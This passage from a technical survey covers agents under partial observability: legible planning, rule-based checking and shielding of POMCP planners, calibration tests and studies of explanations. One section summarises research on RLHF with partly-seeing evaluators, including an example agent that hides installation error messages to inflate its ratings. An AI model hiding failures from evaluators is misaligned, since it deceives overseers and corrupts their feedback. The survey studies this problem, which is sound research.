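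Luebbers and colleagues recommend comparing outcomes when the robot is likely to have better information than the person, and showing probabilities when the person might have better information. The study supports only the first recommendation, because the drones' advice was good throughout. The second is still plausible, because a player who has already dug at a spot that the map marks as promising can see that the drones are wrong, but would have no way to check a predicted number of treasures.

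### Acting so that an observer can follow

A robot can also choose its movements so that people understand it without an explanation. Researchers call such behaviour *legible* if it reveals the agent's goal, *explicable* if it matches what an observer expects, and *predictable* if the observer can easily guess what comes next. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) explains that legibility matters when the observer doesn't know the goal, while predictability assumes that they do. *Explicability?* (2018) adds that an observer can be wrong about the goal and still find the behaviour predictable or explicable.

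*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* applies these ideas to an observer with a limited view. An agent moves through a maze where the observer can see only some of the cells, and at every step the agent receives a penalty that depends on what the observer probably believes.

| Property | Penalty at each step | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Distance between the observer's belief about the goal and the truth | Went to a visible cell that pointed to its goal, and returned there several times before going on |
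| Explicable | Probability the observer gives to random wandering | Went straight to a visible cell that fitted every possible goal |
| Predictable | Chance that the observer's best guess about the next step is wrong | Showed itself early, to settle which route it was taking |

When the observer had only a 50% chance of noticing the agent in a visible cell, the legible agent took a longer route with more visible cells. When the observer reliably noticed the agent, legibility lengthened the trip by about two moves for one goal and eight for another.

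An agent penalized only for unpredictable actions kept choosing "down" forever in a hidden part of the maze and never reached its goal. The observer thought the agent was somewhere else, where "down" was the sensible move, so every prediction was correct. Adding a small penalty for each move fixed this. Correct predictions are therefore weak evidence that an observer understands an agent's situation.

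These results depend on a simulated observer who knows the maze, expects the agent to take the shortest route with occasional slips, and updates by Bayes' rule. A real person who saw a robot return to the same spot three times might well conclude that it was broken. The agent also sees the full state, unlike a Tiger agent, and an earlier framework in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) similarly lets the robot fully observe its own activities. An agent that couldn't see the full state would have to plan with two beliefs, its own and the observer's, as the robot in Chitnis and colleagues' work does.

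### When the person has the poorer view

People who teach or grade an agent may see less than it does. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021) asked people with no machine-learning experience to guide an agent through a Minecraft maze they could only partly see. The first experiment had 24 participants. The second had 30 and added water that ended the attempt if the agent entered it.

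Each participant taught four agents. One followed a piece of advice for a single step, one for five steps, one after a two-second delay, and one only 60% of the time. Participants consistently rated the unreliable agent worst and found it by far the most frustrating. When explaining their frustration, 67% of participants in the first experiment and 50% in the second mentioned whether the agent did what they told it.

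In an earlier study with a fully visible maze, people rated the delayed agent worst. In the partly hidden mazes, it did about as well as the two agents that obeyed at once, and when there was water it caused the least frustration. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the delay gives people time to think, although this comparison is between different groups of people. The delay also made training take much longer when there was water.

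They recommend that agents follow advice as closely as possible. This recommendation is based on people's satisfaction, and the experiments did not separate good advice from bad. If the agent can see water that the teacher cannot, it should treat the advice as it would any fallible answer. If it refuses the advice, it also needs to explain why, because a refusal without a reason looks much like the unreliability that annoyed people most.

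A person's limited view matters more when their judgement is used to train the agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare pairs of runs, and the system learns a reward function from their choices. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the case where evaluators see only part of each run. They assume that the agent sees the full state and that this state fully determines what the evaluators see. The evaluators form beliefs about what happened and tend to choose the run with the higher expected reward under those beliefs. With unlimited comparisons, standard training then favours the policy that looks best to the evaluators, even if another policy is better.

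Lang and colleagues prove that if these policies differ, the favoured one has at least one of two faults compared with a truly optimal policy. One is *deceptive inflation*, where the policy looks better partly because evaluators overestimate it more. The other is *overjustification*, where the policy gives up real reward to stop evaluators from underestimating it.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" illustrates deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and no attempt is worth 0. An evaluator who sees the error scores the run at −5. An evaluator who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure scores it at −0.5. Hiding the error therefore raises the score by 4.5 without improving anything. Evaluators who are too suspicious cause overjustification instead. If they assume that an empty log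 means the agent skipped the task, the agent learns to produce long logs that they would rather not read.

Real evaluators have made this kind of mistake. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a case in which people watching videos of a robot hand sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. Training an agent on people's ratings of its explanations would similarly reward explanations for looking good. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem from another, in which users mispredict how an AI system's advice will turn out for them.

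A developer could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view by modelling the evaluator's beliefs. This produced the best policy in three of four toy tests with a simulated evaluator, while standard training produced it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the evaluator would mind the hiding. The correction also requires knowing what the evaluator believes, although small errors about this matter little when the feedback is otherwise enough to determine the reward.

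*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) asks whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals, rather than pursuing their approval, would ever hide information from them. It often would not. In one example, the assistant tries to install a program, which works half the time. The person can then do nothing, which is worth 0, or run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the program is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log showing whether the installation worked, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. With a log, they run it only when it will work, and the average rises from 0 to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures.

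Emmons and colleagues also find three situations in which the best assistant does hide something.

| Reason for hiding | Example | When the reason disappears |
|---|---|---|
| To pass on what only the assistant knows | It removes incompatible versions from a list of available software | It knows nothing extra, or can send messages freely |
| To learn what the person wants | It makes two similar computers look like different types, and notes which one the person picks | The person acts optimally, or both can send messages freely |
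| To prevent mistakes | It shows a short summary instead of the full manual | The person always picks the better option |

The last reason is fragile because it depends on how the model represents human error. In the example, the person chooses between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The summary identifies the better setting, and the manual also gives its exact value. The model assumes that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, so knowing that the better setting is worth only 1 makes them more likely to choose the worse one. With the model's error rate set to a standard value, the person earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include the length of the text.

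Their simulations support the first reason. A simulated person chose among five products, and the assistant could hide some of what the person knew about them. Hiding information did harm when the assistant had no private information, and became more useful as the assistant had more. Nobody has tested these results on people. The assumption of effortless communication is also idealized, since messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

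The analysis also shows that the person can keep accurate beliefs if they know how the assistant decides what to hide. Someone who knows that it removes incompatible software can infer that every version on the list will work, while someone unaware of this may conclude that the missing versions don't exist. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell users when they hide something and let them override that choice. In the software example, a line under the list could give the number of incompatible versions removed, with a button to show them.

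## Checking decisions against an expert's rules about beliefs

An engineer who knows a task well often knows roughly how an agent should act on its beliefs, but not the exact numbers. For example, a warehouse robot should drive fast only when it is fairly sure the aisle is clear, but "fairly sure" could mean 80% or 99%. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) uses such expectations to check a planner's recorded decisions. Its method, XPOMCP, calculates the numbers from the record and flags the decisions that fit the resulting rule badly. XPOMCP therefore selects decisions that an expert would not expect, unlike scores that select decisions by what is at stake.

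### A rule with blanks

Mazzi and colleagues designed XPOMCP for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), a planner that can handle very large POMDPs. POMCP represents its belief as a collection of sampled hidden states. Before each action, it simulates many possible futures from these samples and picks the action with the best average result. It plans only for the beliefs it reaches, so it never produces a complete policy that an engineer could read.

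The engineer therefore starts by recording the planner's belief and action at every step. An expert then writes a *rule template*, a rule with blanks in place of the numbers. In the template for Tiger, the planner listens while neither door's probability of hiding the treasure is above $x$, and opens a door once its probability is at least $y$. The expert requires $y$ to be above 0.9, and $x$ and $y$ to each have the same value for both doors.

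A program called a MAX-SMT solver fills in the blanks. It takes a list of logical and numerical conditions, some hard and some soft, and looks for numbers that satisfy all the hard conditions and as many of the soft ones as possible. The expert's requirements are hard conditions. Each recorded decision adds soft conditions. If the agent opened a door, its belief should be at or above the threshold for opening, and if it did something else, its belief should be below. These conditions are soft because real planners hardly ever follow a short rule exactly, so a solver that had to satisfy every condition would usually find no answer.

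Suppose an agent listened at beliefs of 0.5, 0.85 and 0.85, and opened the likelier door at beliefs of 0.5, 0.970 and 0.970. Any opening threshold above 0.9 and up to 0.970 leaves one exception, the door opened at 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would account for that decision but turn all three listens into exceptions. It would also violate the expert's requirement. When several thresholds do equally well, XPOMCP chooses the one closest to the recorded beliefs, here 0.970.

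Some exceptions lie just outside the rule because the rule is only an approximation. To separate these from more serious ones, XPOMCP generates many random beliefs that satisfy the rule and finds the one nearest to each exception. It uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities in two beliefs $P$ and $Q$:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{P_i}-\sqrt{Q_i}\big)^2}$$

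The distance is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs that share no possible state. The square roots give extra weight to differences near certainty. In Tiger, beliefs of 0.85 and 0.966 are 0.15 apart, while beliefs of 0.5 and 0.616 are 0.08 apart, although both pairs differ by 11.6 percentage points. XPOMCP flags an exception if its distance from the rule reaches a threshold set by the engineer.

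### The thresholds for Tiger

Mazzi and colleagues deliberately gave POMCP one wrong setting and recorded 1,000 runs of Tiger. XPOMCP used this record to produce a rule for listening at probabilities up to 0.847 and opening a door at probabilities of 0.966 or higher.

These thresholds closely match the beliefs of 0.85 and 0.970 that follow leads of one sound and two sounds, respectively. The small differences probably arise because POMCP estimates its belief from samples. No recorded belief fell between the two thresholds, so there is no evidence of what the planner would do at, for example, 0.92. The rule shows that the planner should wait for a lead of two sounds, but not the exact probability at which it would switch from listening to opening.

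Of the 2,659 decisions in the record, 1,058 broke the rule, but XPOMCP flagged only 637. The other 421 were very close to the limit, such as a decision to listen at a belief of 0.8471 when the limit was 0.8470. The flagged decisions included opening a door at 0.860 and opening one at 0.5, when the agent had no idea where the tiger was. Tiger is small enough that Mazzi and colleagues could compute the optimal policy, and the flagged decisions were exactly those that differed from it.

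### Planted errors

The faulty setting was the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward, which is 110 in Tiger. If an engineer sets this number too low, POMCP can settle on an action before it has explored the alternatives properly. The mistake is realistic because engineers have to choose the number by hand. It is also hard to notice, since it causes errors only occasionally.

Mazzi and colleagues tested three wrong settings, with 50 records of 1,000 runs for each. They compared XPOMCP with isolation forest, a standard method for detecting unusual data points without expert input.

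| Setting | Wrong decisions | AUC, XPOMCP | AUC, isolation forest | F1, XPOMCP | F1, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.993 | 0.964 | 0.979 | 0.020 |
| 65 | 2.0% | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.771 |
| 40 | 23.7% | 0.995 | 0.675 | 0.980 | 0.437 |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong decision as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors that the method flags, and a perfect method scores 1.

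Isolation forest assumes that anomalies are rare. When nearly a quarter of decisions were wrong, its F1 score was not much higher than 0.384, the score it would have got by flagging every decision. When errors were very rare, it flagged about 1% of decisions, roughly 25 times the number that were wrong.

The comparison mainly shows how much the expert's knowledge helps, since isolation forest had none. In the record described above, the doors opened at 0.860 and 0.5 both violate the expert's requirement of more than 0.9, so simply checking that requirement would have caught them without a solver. The F1 scores are also somewhat inflated for both methods, because Mazzi and colleagues chose each flagging threshold by its score on the test records. An engineer with a new problem would have no known errors to tune the threshold on.

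### A robot that drives too fast

The second test used a robot that follows a path of eight segments. Each segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, and the robot has only noisy hints about which. It gets more reward for driving faster, but the chance of a collision at full speed is 2.8% in a clear segment, 11% in a lightly obstructed one and 25% in a heavily obstructed one. The best policy was too hard to compute because there are 6,561 possible hidden states, so Mazzi and colleagues inspected the flagged decisions by hand.

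XPOMCP's rule allowed full speed if the segment was at least 91.0% likely to be clear, or at most 1.3% likely to be heavily obstructed, or at least 83.8% likely to be clear and at least 13.2% likely to be lightly obstructed. Of 3,500 decisions, 33 broke the rule and XPOMCP flagged 4. The five most distant exceptions were all decisions to drive at full speed:

| Belief in clear | Belief in lightly obstructed | Belief in heavily obstructed | Chance of collision | Distance from rule | Flagged |
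|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 12.9% | 0.353 | Yes |
| 0.261 | 0.461 | 0.278 | 12.8% | 0.309 | Yes |
| 0.671 | 0.198 | 0.131 | 7.3% | 0.172 | Yes |
| 0.678 | 0.228 | 0.094 | 6.8% | 0.139 | Yes |
| 0.775 | 0.196 | 0.029 | 5.1% | 0.041 | No |

In the top row, the robot drove at full speed with a nearly uniform belief, so it had almost no information about the segment. Mazzi and colleagues picked the flagging threshold of 0.1 after looking at the distances, but any threshold from 0.05 to 0.13 would have flagged the same four decisions.

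### Blocking actions that break the rule

A follow-up paper, *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021), uses the rules to prevent unexpected decisions while the planner runs. Before each decision, a *shield* checks each action and allows it if no rule covers it, if the current belief satisfies its rule, or if the belief is within a distance of 0.10 of satisfying it. POMCP then picks the best allowed action. If the shield allows none, the agent takes a safe default action chosen by the designer, such as listening.

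In Tiger, with the setting at 40, the shield raised the average reward from −4.17 to 3.70, the same as with the correct setting. XPOMCP had learned the shield's rule from the faulty planner's own record. The recovery was complete because a rule of this form can reproduce the best Tiger policy exactly, which is unlikely in larger problems. The results for the driving robot, whose correct setting is 103, were more mixed:

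| Setting | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 |
| 90 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 12 |
| 70 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 51 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 171 |

The shield helped even with the correct setting, because POMCP's simulations occasionally underestimate the risk of driving fast. With the setting at 50, the improvement was not statistically significant. The rule covered only full speed, so the shield did not prevent the planner's many bad decisions at lower speeds.

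*Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) adds an explicit limit on risk. It also tests the shield on a robot that uses a noisy sensor to judge which rocks are valuable enough to collect. With 2,048 simulations per decision, the shield stopped the robot from collecting rocks unless it was at least about 80% sure they were valuable. This raised the average reward from 8.8 to 10.3, about the same as the planner averaged without a shield when it ran twice as many simulations.

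For the driving robot, the risk of collision at full speed must be below 5%, but this requirement applies only to the belief that exactly meets both of the rule's thresholds. The rule allows full speed if either threshold is met. A robot that was certain its segment was lightly obstructed would put the chance of heavy obstruction at zero, so it could drive at full speed even though its risk of collision would be 11%. A designer can avoid this by calculating the risk from the current belief before each decision.

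*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) starts from a formal safety requirement instead of an expert's rule. The agent must reach its goal with probability one and enter unsafe states with probability zero. This avoids choosing thresholds, but such a shield would never let an agent in the Tiger problem open a door, because no number of sounds reduces the risk of meeting the tiger to zero.

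### When the planner is right and the rule is wrong

An exception shows that the planner and the expert disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose an expert mistakenly writes that the robot should drive fast only in heavily obstructed segments. As Mazzi and colleagues explain, XPOMCP would then report many exceptions, and the worst would be a decision to drive fast when the robot is 99% sure the segment is clear. The expert would quickly spot the mistake. Their 2023 paper contains a similar slip, since it defines $p(\textit{left})$ as the probability that the tiger is on the left but prints a rule for opening the left door when $p(\textit{left})$ is high.

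Other disagreements are harder to settle because the planner may account for something the rule leaves out. The rule for driving speed, for example, is based only on the current segment, while POMCP plans for the whole path and has access to the elapsed time.

The learned Tiger rule can reject a good decision. Suppose an engineer applies it to the undiscounted game that ends after one door, where a good planner waits for a lead of three sounds and so still listens at a belief of 0.970. The rule allows listening only up to 0.847, and the distance between the two beliefs is 0.16, so XPOMCP would flag the decision. A shield would make the agent open the door, which reduces the expected total reward from 5.2 to 4.0. Since a mistaken flag wastes only a little of a reviewer's time, it is sensible to use a rule for flagging first, and to build a shield from it only after someone has looked at the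 exceptions.

### Learning the rules from good runs

Mazzi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is "prone to bias" and that even experts may not know what form a rule should take. *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP* (Mazzi, Meli and colleagues, 2023) calls it unrealistic to expect users to supply the rules in complex problems. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for short logical rules that account for recorded examples. The expert supplies only the vocabulary for the rules, such as the distance to a rock and the probability that it is valuable. The search favours the rules with the fewest terms because they are easier to interpret, as *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) explains.

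One learned rule is to collect a rock when the robot is standing on it and puts the probability that it is valuable at 90% or more. The planner starts its search as if it had already tried the action suggested by such a rule ten times with good results, but with enough simulations it can still choose a different action. This makes bad rules less harmful. Rules learned from poorer runs lowered the reward by less than 14% on the smaller grids and raised it by about 50% on the largest.

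Handwritten rules can still work better than learned ones. On a 20-by-20 grid with 20 rocks, *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, Castellini and Farinelli, 2024) reports an average reward of 9.8 with no rules, 14.0 with learned rules and 16.3 with handwritten ones. The handwritten rules take into account how many times the robot has already checked a rock. The learned rules can't do this, though they can refer to whether the robot has already collected the rock.

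Learned rules are also less useful for finding mistakes. Nobody has stated what the planner ought to do, so an exception shows only that the planner acted differently from usual. If the planner makes the same mistake in most of the recorded runs, the mistake becomes part of the rule. Many exceptions will be harmless, since the rules in the 2023 study were guaranteed to cover only about 73% of the examples. In *From POMDP executions to policy specifications*, Meli, Mazzi and colleagues attach a confidence level to the rules they learn, which could help a reviewer decide which exceptions to ignore.

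### Wrong beliefs and unreadable ones

XPOMCP checks whether an action suits the planner's belief, but not whether the belief is right. For example, the Tiger agent that overestimates its hearing opens the right door after two sounds from the left, because it believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.970. The correct probability is 0.775, so the decision is bad. XPOMCP would not flag it and a shield would not block it, because the action follows the rule given the agent's belief.

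For a trained network, an engineer would have to use a probe's output in place of a recorded belief. That would be an advantage in this example, because a well-fitted probe's output would be 0.22 away from the threshold for opening a door, and XPOMCP would flag the decision. But an inaccurate probe would produce false flags, so the engineer would need to check the probe before blaming the agent.

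Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn logical rules from agents trained by reinforcement learning. For each action, they measure the *activation rate*, which is how well the rules match what the agent does. An engineer can use it to find the actions for which the match is poor. Their framework is based on MDPs, so the rules can refer directly to the state. For an agent that cannot see the full state, the rules would need terms for what the agent remembers, such as which way the sign pointed in the T-Maze, and someone would first have to recover those facts from the agent's memory.

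## Testing whether flags and explanations work

Flags and explanations are usually based on the agent's belief or an estimate of it, so developers should test that first. If the belief is wrong, the agent may stay silent when it should ask, and confidently tell people something false. A developer can then count how often the flags pick out the right situations, and measure whether people perform better with the agent's explanations than without them.

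### Is the belief right?

A developer can check an agent's calibration in a simulator, which holds the true state. The developer runs the agent many times, groups its statements into bands by their stated probability, and compares the probabilities in each band with the share of statements that were true.

Calibration alone is a weak standard. A Tiger agent that always gave each door a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated and useless. Testers therefore also score each probability separately, usually with the Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and truth) or the log score. If $q_i$ is the probability the agent gave to whatever turned out to be the case in the $i$th of $N$ decisions, the log score is

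$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln q_i$$

Lower is better for both scores, but the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

Suppose the one-shot Tiger agent assumes its hearing is right 85% of the time, but it is right only 60% of the time. The agent hears two sounds from the left.

| | Agent's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the tiger is on the left | 0.970 | 0.692 |
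| Expected reward from opening the right door | +6.7 | −23.8 |
| Best action | Open the right door | Walk away |
| Value of learning where the tiger is | 3.3 | 10 |

If asking a person reduces the reward by 5, this agent opens the door without asking, even though an answer would improve its result by 33.8 on average. This improvement exceeds the correct value of 10 because that value applies to an agent that would otherwise walk away, whereas this one is about to open a door.

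A calibration check in the real conditions would expose the problem quickly. When the agent states a belief of 0.970, the tiger is on the expected side only 69% of the time. Among 20 such decisions, a calibrated agent would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong four or more times, while this agent would have a 91% chance. Its Brier score on these decisions is 0.290 and its log score is 1.10, both worse than the 0.25 and 0.69 it would get by always answering 0.5.

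The same agent would pass the check in a simulator where its hearing really was right 85% of the time.

### Confident errors in language-model agents

Some current agents are often wrong when they are confident. In *Grounded in Imagination*, Li, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model planner that does simulated household chores. The planner writes its own questions about hidden facts and gives each possible answer a probability. Li and colleagues compared its answers with the simulator's hidden state. The second column of the table covers answers to which the planner gave a probability of 0.8 or higher after seeing relevant evidence.

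| Hidden fact | Confident answers that were wrong | Brier score | Brier score for an even guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which storage spot loses items | 0% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Which meal the food is for | 23.5% | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| What triggers changes in the room | 32.2% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| How to divide the food | 56.5% | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| What a visitor intends | 65.2% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Which items a helper will deliver | 65.9% | 1.22 | 0.91 |

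This version of the Brier score sums the squared gaps over all possible answers, so it can exceed 1. The planner beat an even guess on only two of the six facts.

It made no confident errors about the storage spot, where it chose from three fixed answers. It did much worse when it had to come up with the possible answers itself. In the helper task, its list included the true answer only 26% of the time before the evidence arrived, and evidence cannot raise the probability of an answer that is not on the list. Missing answers are only part of the explanation, because in the food-dividing task the list included the true answer 92% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the numbers work mainly as rankings. They are still useful as rankings, since on tasks where the room changes, the planner needed 44.1 rounds with them and 49.8 without them.

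Calibration matters for behaviour only if the agent acts on the belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, tested this on Tiger with an older language model, GPT-4o. One version of the agent saw only the latest sound, another kept a belief in words, and a third received the exact probabilities from a separate program. Each version played 40 games. The first two opened a door immediately in every game and found the treasure 80% of the time, for an average reward of −12. The third usually listened first and found the treasure 95% of the time. When the program ignored the sounds and kept the belief at 0.5, the agent listened until time ran out in 23 of 25 games, so it evidently acted on the belief it was given. The program used the correct figure for how accurately the agent hears, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a wrong one.

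Chattopadhayay and Halder also planned a consistency test. An agent that acts on its belief should behave the same way after "left" as after "left, right, left", because both lead to a belief of 0.85. They found no such pairs of histories in the Tiger games they ran, so they could not measure consistency.

### Catching confident errors

One remedy is an ensemble, which is several models trained separately on the same task. If the models disagree, the agent can flag the situation even if each model is confident. Suppose three models estimate the accuracy of the Tiger agent's hearing at 85%, 70% and 60%. After two matching sounds, their beliefs are 0.970, 0.845 and 0.692, and opening a door is the better choice only under the first model. But if all three models learned the 85% figure from the same faulty simulator, they would agree on 0.970 and the agent would raise no flag.

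Outside checks do not depend on the agent's confidence. In Tiger, an engineer can check the agent's hearing without knowing where the tiger is. Two sounds heard while the tiger stays behind the same door match 74.5% of the time if the hearing is 85% accurate, but only 52% of the time if it is 60% accurate. If nearly half the pairs disagree, an agent that assumes 85% accuracy is wrong. This check works because the errors in Tiger are independent. A microphone that always picked up an echo from the left would give matching sounds even when the tiger was on the right.

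A developer can also send a random sample of decisions to a person to check, including decisions the agent is sure about. If one decision in 20 is sampled, collecting 20 checks at a belief of 0.970 takes about 400 decisions at that belief. Waiting for outcomes is a poor substitute for these checks because an agent that walks away never finds out where the tiger was.

*Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) compares four ways to time such checks, in three simulated environments with known true states. Agents check their surroundings when their uncertainty is high, at regular intervals, at random, or with privileged guidance. If an agent's own uncertainty is a good guide to when to check, checks timed by it should do better than regular or random ones.

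### Finding the part that failed

*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) proposes testing an agent's beliefs, forecasts, actions and objective separately. In the Tiger example, the belief of 0.970 is wrong, and so is the forecast of +6.7 that follows from it. But opening a door is the right action at a belief of 0.970, and the rewards match what the designer wants. The engineer should therefore correct the accuracy assumed for the agent's hearing and leave the policy unchanged.

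Dixon demonstrates the framework on an investment agent that uses a language model to estimate the probabilities of five market conditions. The agent gave "crisis" an average probability of 0.550, but only six of the 18 periods, or 0.333, counted as crises. For "inflation shock", the average was 0.165 and the actual frequency 0.167, which Dixon calls almost perfect calibration. But matching averages are weak evidence, because they do not show that the probability was high at the right times. Giving inflation shock a probability of 0.167 in every period would have produced a Brier score of 0.139, slightly better than the agent's 0.142.

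Despite these beliefs, the agent scored higher than five other investment strategies on a measure that rewards returns and penalizes risk. Good results are therefore not proof of good beliefs, at least over such a short period. The true market condition is never visible, so Dixon labeled each period using the returns that followed. He describes the results as exploratory.

### Do the flags catch the cases that matter?

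A flag can miss a case that matters or raise a false alarm. To count either error, a tester needs a definition of "matters" that does not depend on the score behind the flag. If a flag is meant to ask for input, a sensible definition is that a case matters when, according to the correct belief, the benefit of an answer would outweigh the harm from asking.

Suppose the one-shot Tiger agent with 60% hearing always hears two sounds, and can then ask a person who knows where the tiger is, for a penalty of 5. Even after matching sounds, an answer is worth at least 10, more than the penalty, so the agent should ask in every game. But it assumes its hearing is 85% accurate, so it asks only when the sounds disagree, which happens in 48% of games. It raises no false alarms but misses the other 52%. Its average reward is −10, compared with +5 if it always asked. A tester who reviewed only the flagged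 decisions would find every flag justified and see none of the missed cases, so the review must also sample unflagged decisions.

Li and colleagues did not test flags, but their counts show what would have happened if the planner had asked for help whenever its best answer had a probability below 0.8. Over the six tasks, the best answer was wrong in 766 of 2,091 rounds after the evidence arrived, and this rule would have missed 458 of these errors (60%). It would have caught every error about storage spots but missed 88% of the errors about meals. About half of the 634 flags it raised would have come when the best answer was right.

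A single early flag might prevent several of the errors counted in these figures, because a mistake can last for many rounds. A flag on a right answer is also not necessarily a false alarm. For example, a Tiger agent with a correct belief of 0.85 is usually right about the tiger's position, but it still gains a lot from asking.

Researchers can also measure both error rates by planting known faults. Mazzi and colleagues did this by giving a planner a wrong setting and comparing the flagged decisions with the optimal policy. The planted faults should include wrong beliefs as well as wrong actions, because a method that is good at catching one can miss the other.

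False alarms can outnumber correct flags when important decisions are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 decisions are important, and the flag catches 9 of them but also goes off for 5% of the rest. The person receives about 59 flags, about 50 of them false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the workload but probably miss more of the important decisions, so testers should report flags per hour alongside the error rates.

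In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested explanations in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook together. Constant messages about the agent's current subtask overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Fernandes and Sardinha restricted the messages to particular moments, such as when the person was blocking the agent's path, and left at least six seconds between them. In the main study, people who received these messages did not report a significantly different workload from those who received none.

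Several people who received the messages as text did not notice them until later sessions, but nobody who heard them as speech reported this. An unnoticed flag is effectively a missed case, so a test should measure whether the person responds correctly and in time. A fixed gap between messages could also let a trivial flag delay an urgent one.

### Do people do better?

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation was clear, satisfying or trustworthy. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings measure people's opinions but not whether the explanation helps them do anything. They add that ratings may depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. They recommend measuring people's behaviour, with different tests for those who debug an agent and those who work with one.

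| Purpose | Test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predict the agent's next action | People may guess it easily, and one action says little about a long task |
| Debugging | Identify the agent's overall goal | Researchers must train several agents with different goals |
| Debugging | Identify its next subgoal | Researchers have no agreed definition of a subgoal |
| Debugging | Say what would have to change for it to act differently | The smallest sufficient change is expensive to compute |
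| Teamwork | Complete a task together | A team may succeed without any explanation |
| Teamwork | Avoid getting in each other's way | Conflicts are hard to measure |

Researchers can also time people in either setting, but the times are noisy. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that receives no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing or watching. They still find ratings useful because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike, and because comparing people's confidence with their performance can reveal misleading explanations.

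Four studies show how much the choice of measure and comparison matters. Fernandes and Sardinha measured scores in the cooking game. In *ADESSE*, Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024) had people drive a simulated taxi with advice from an agent that forecasts demand. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict which way an agent would go around obstacles. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay asked people to predict what a simulated car would do on a highway.

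| Study | People | Comparison | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and Sardinha | 38, in separate groups | Text, speech or no explanation | Average score of 114 with explanations and 125 without (not significant) |
| Schleibaum and colleagues | 28, who each tried both versions | ADESSE or LIME, a standard explanation method | Average reward of 98 with ADESSE and 90 with LIME (not significant), and 27% less time per choice (significant) |
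| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | 81, in separate groups | The new explanation, two other kinds or none | Both predictions right for 86% with the new kind, 63% and 67% with the others, and 55% with none (only the last difference was significant) |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | 231, in separate groups | Decision tree, two versions of text, or program code | More correct predictions with the tree than with either text (significant) |

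The cooking study was too small to show that explanations make no difference. Its results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, so they mainly rule out a large benefit. People who heard spoken explanations improved fastest from session to session, but this difference was not significant either. The agent sometimes switched subtasks before finishing one, so its actions no longer matched what it had just told the person.

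People rated ADESSE significantly higher on all seven questions, but the evidence that it improved their driving is weaker, with a p-value of 0.08. The abstract still lists the higher reward alongside the significant results. The study had no group without explanations. LIME showed people up to five separate maps at each step, so ADESSE's advantage in speed may come partly from giving them less to read.

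Alabdulkarim and colleagues compared their explanations with no explanation, and the result was encouraging. But each group had only about 20 people, so the lead over the better of the two other explanations amounts to 18 people out of 21 against 14 out of 21. Their explanations come from extra models that learn how strongly each source of reward influences the agent. Together, these models matched the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% of the time where the influences were strong. This is a useful check of faithfulness, and it suggests that the explanations could mislead people in some of the cases where the actions differed.

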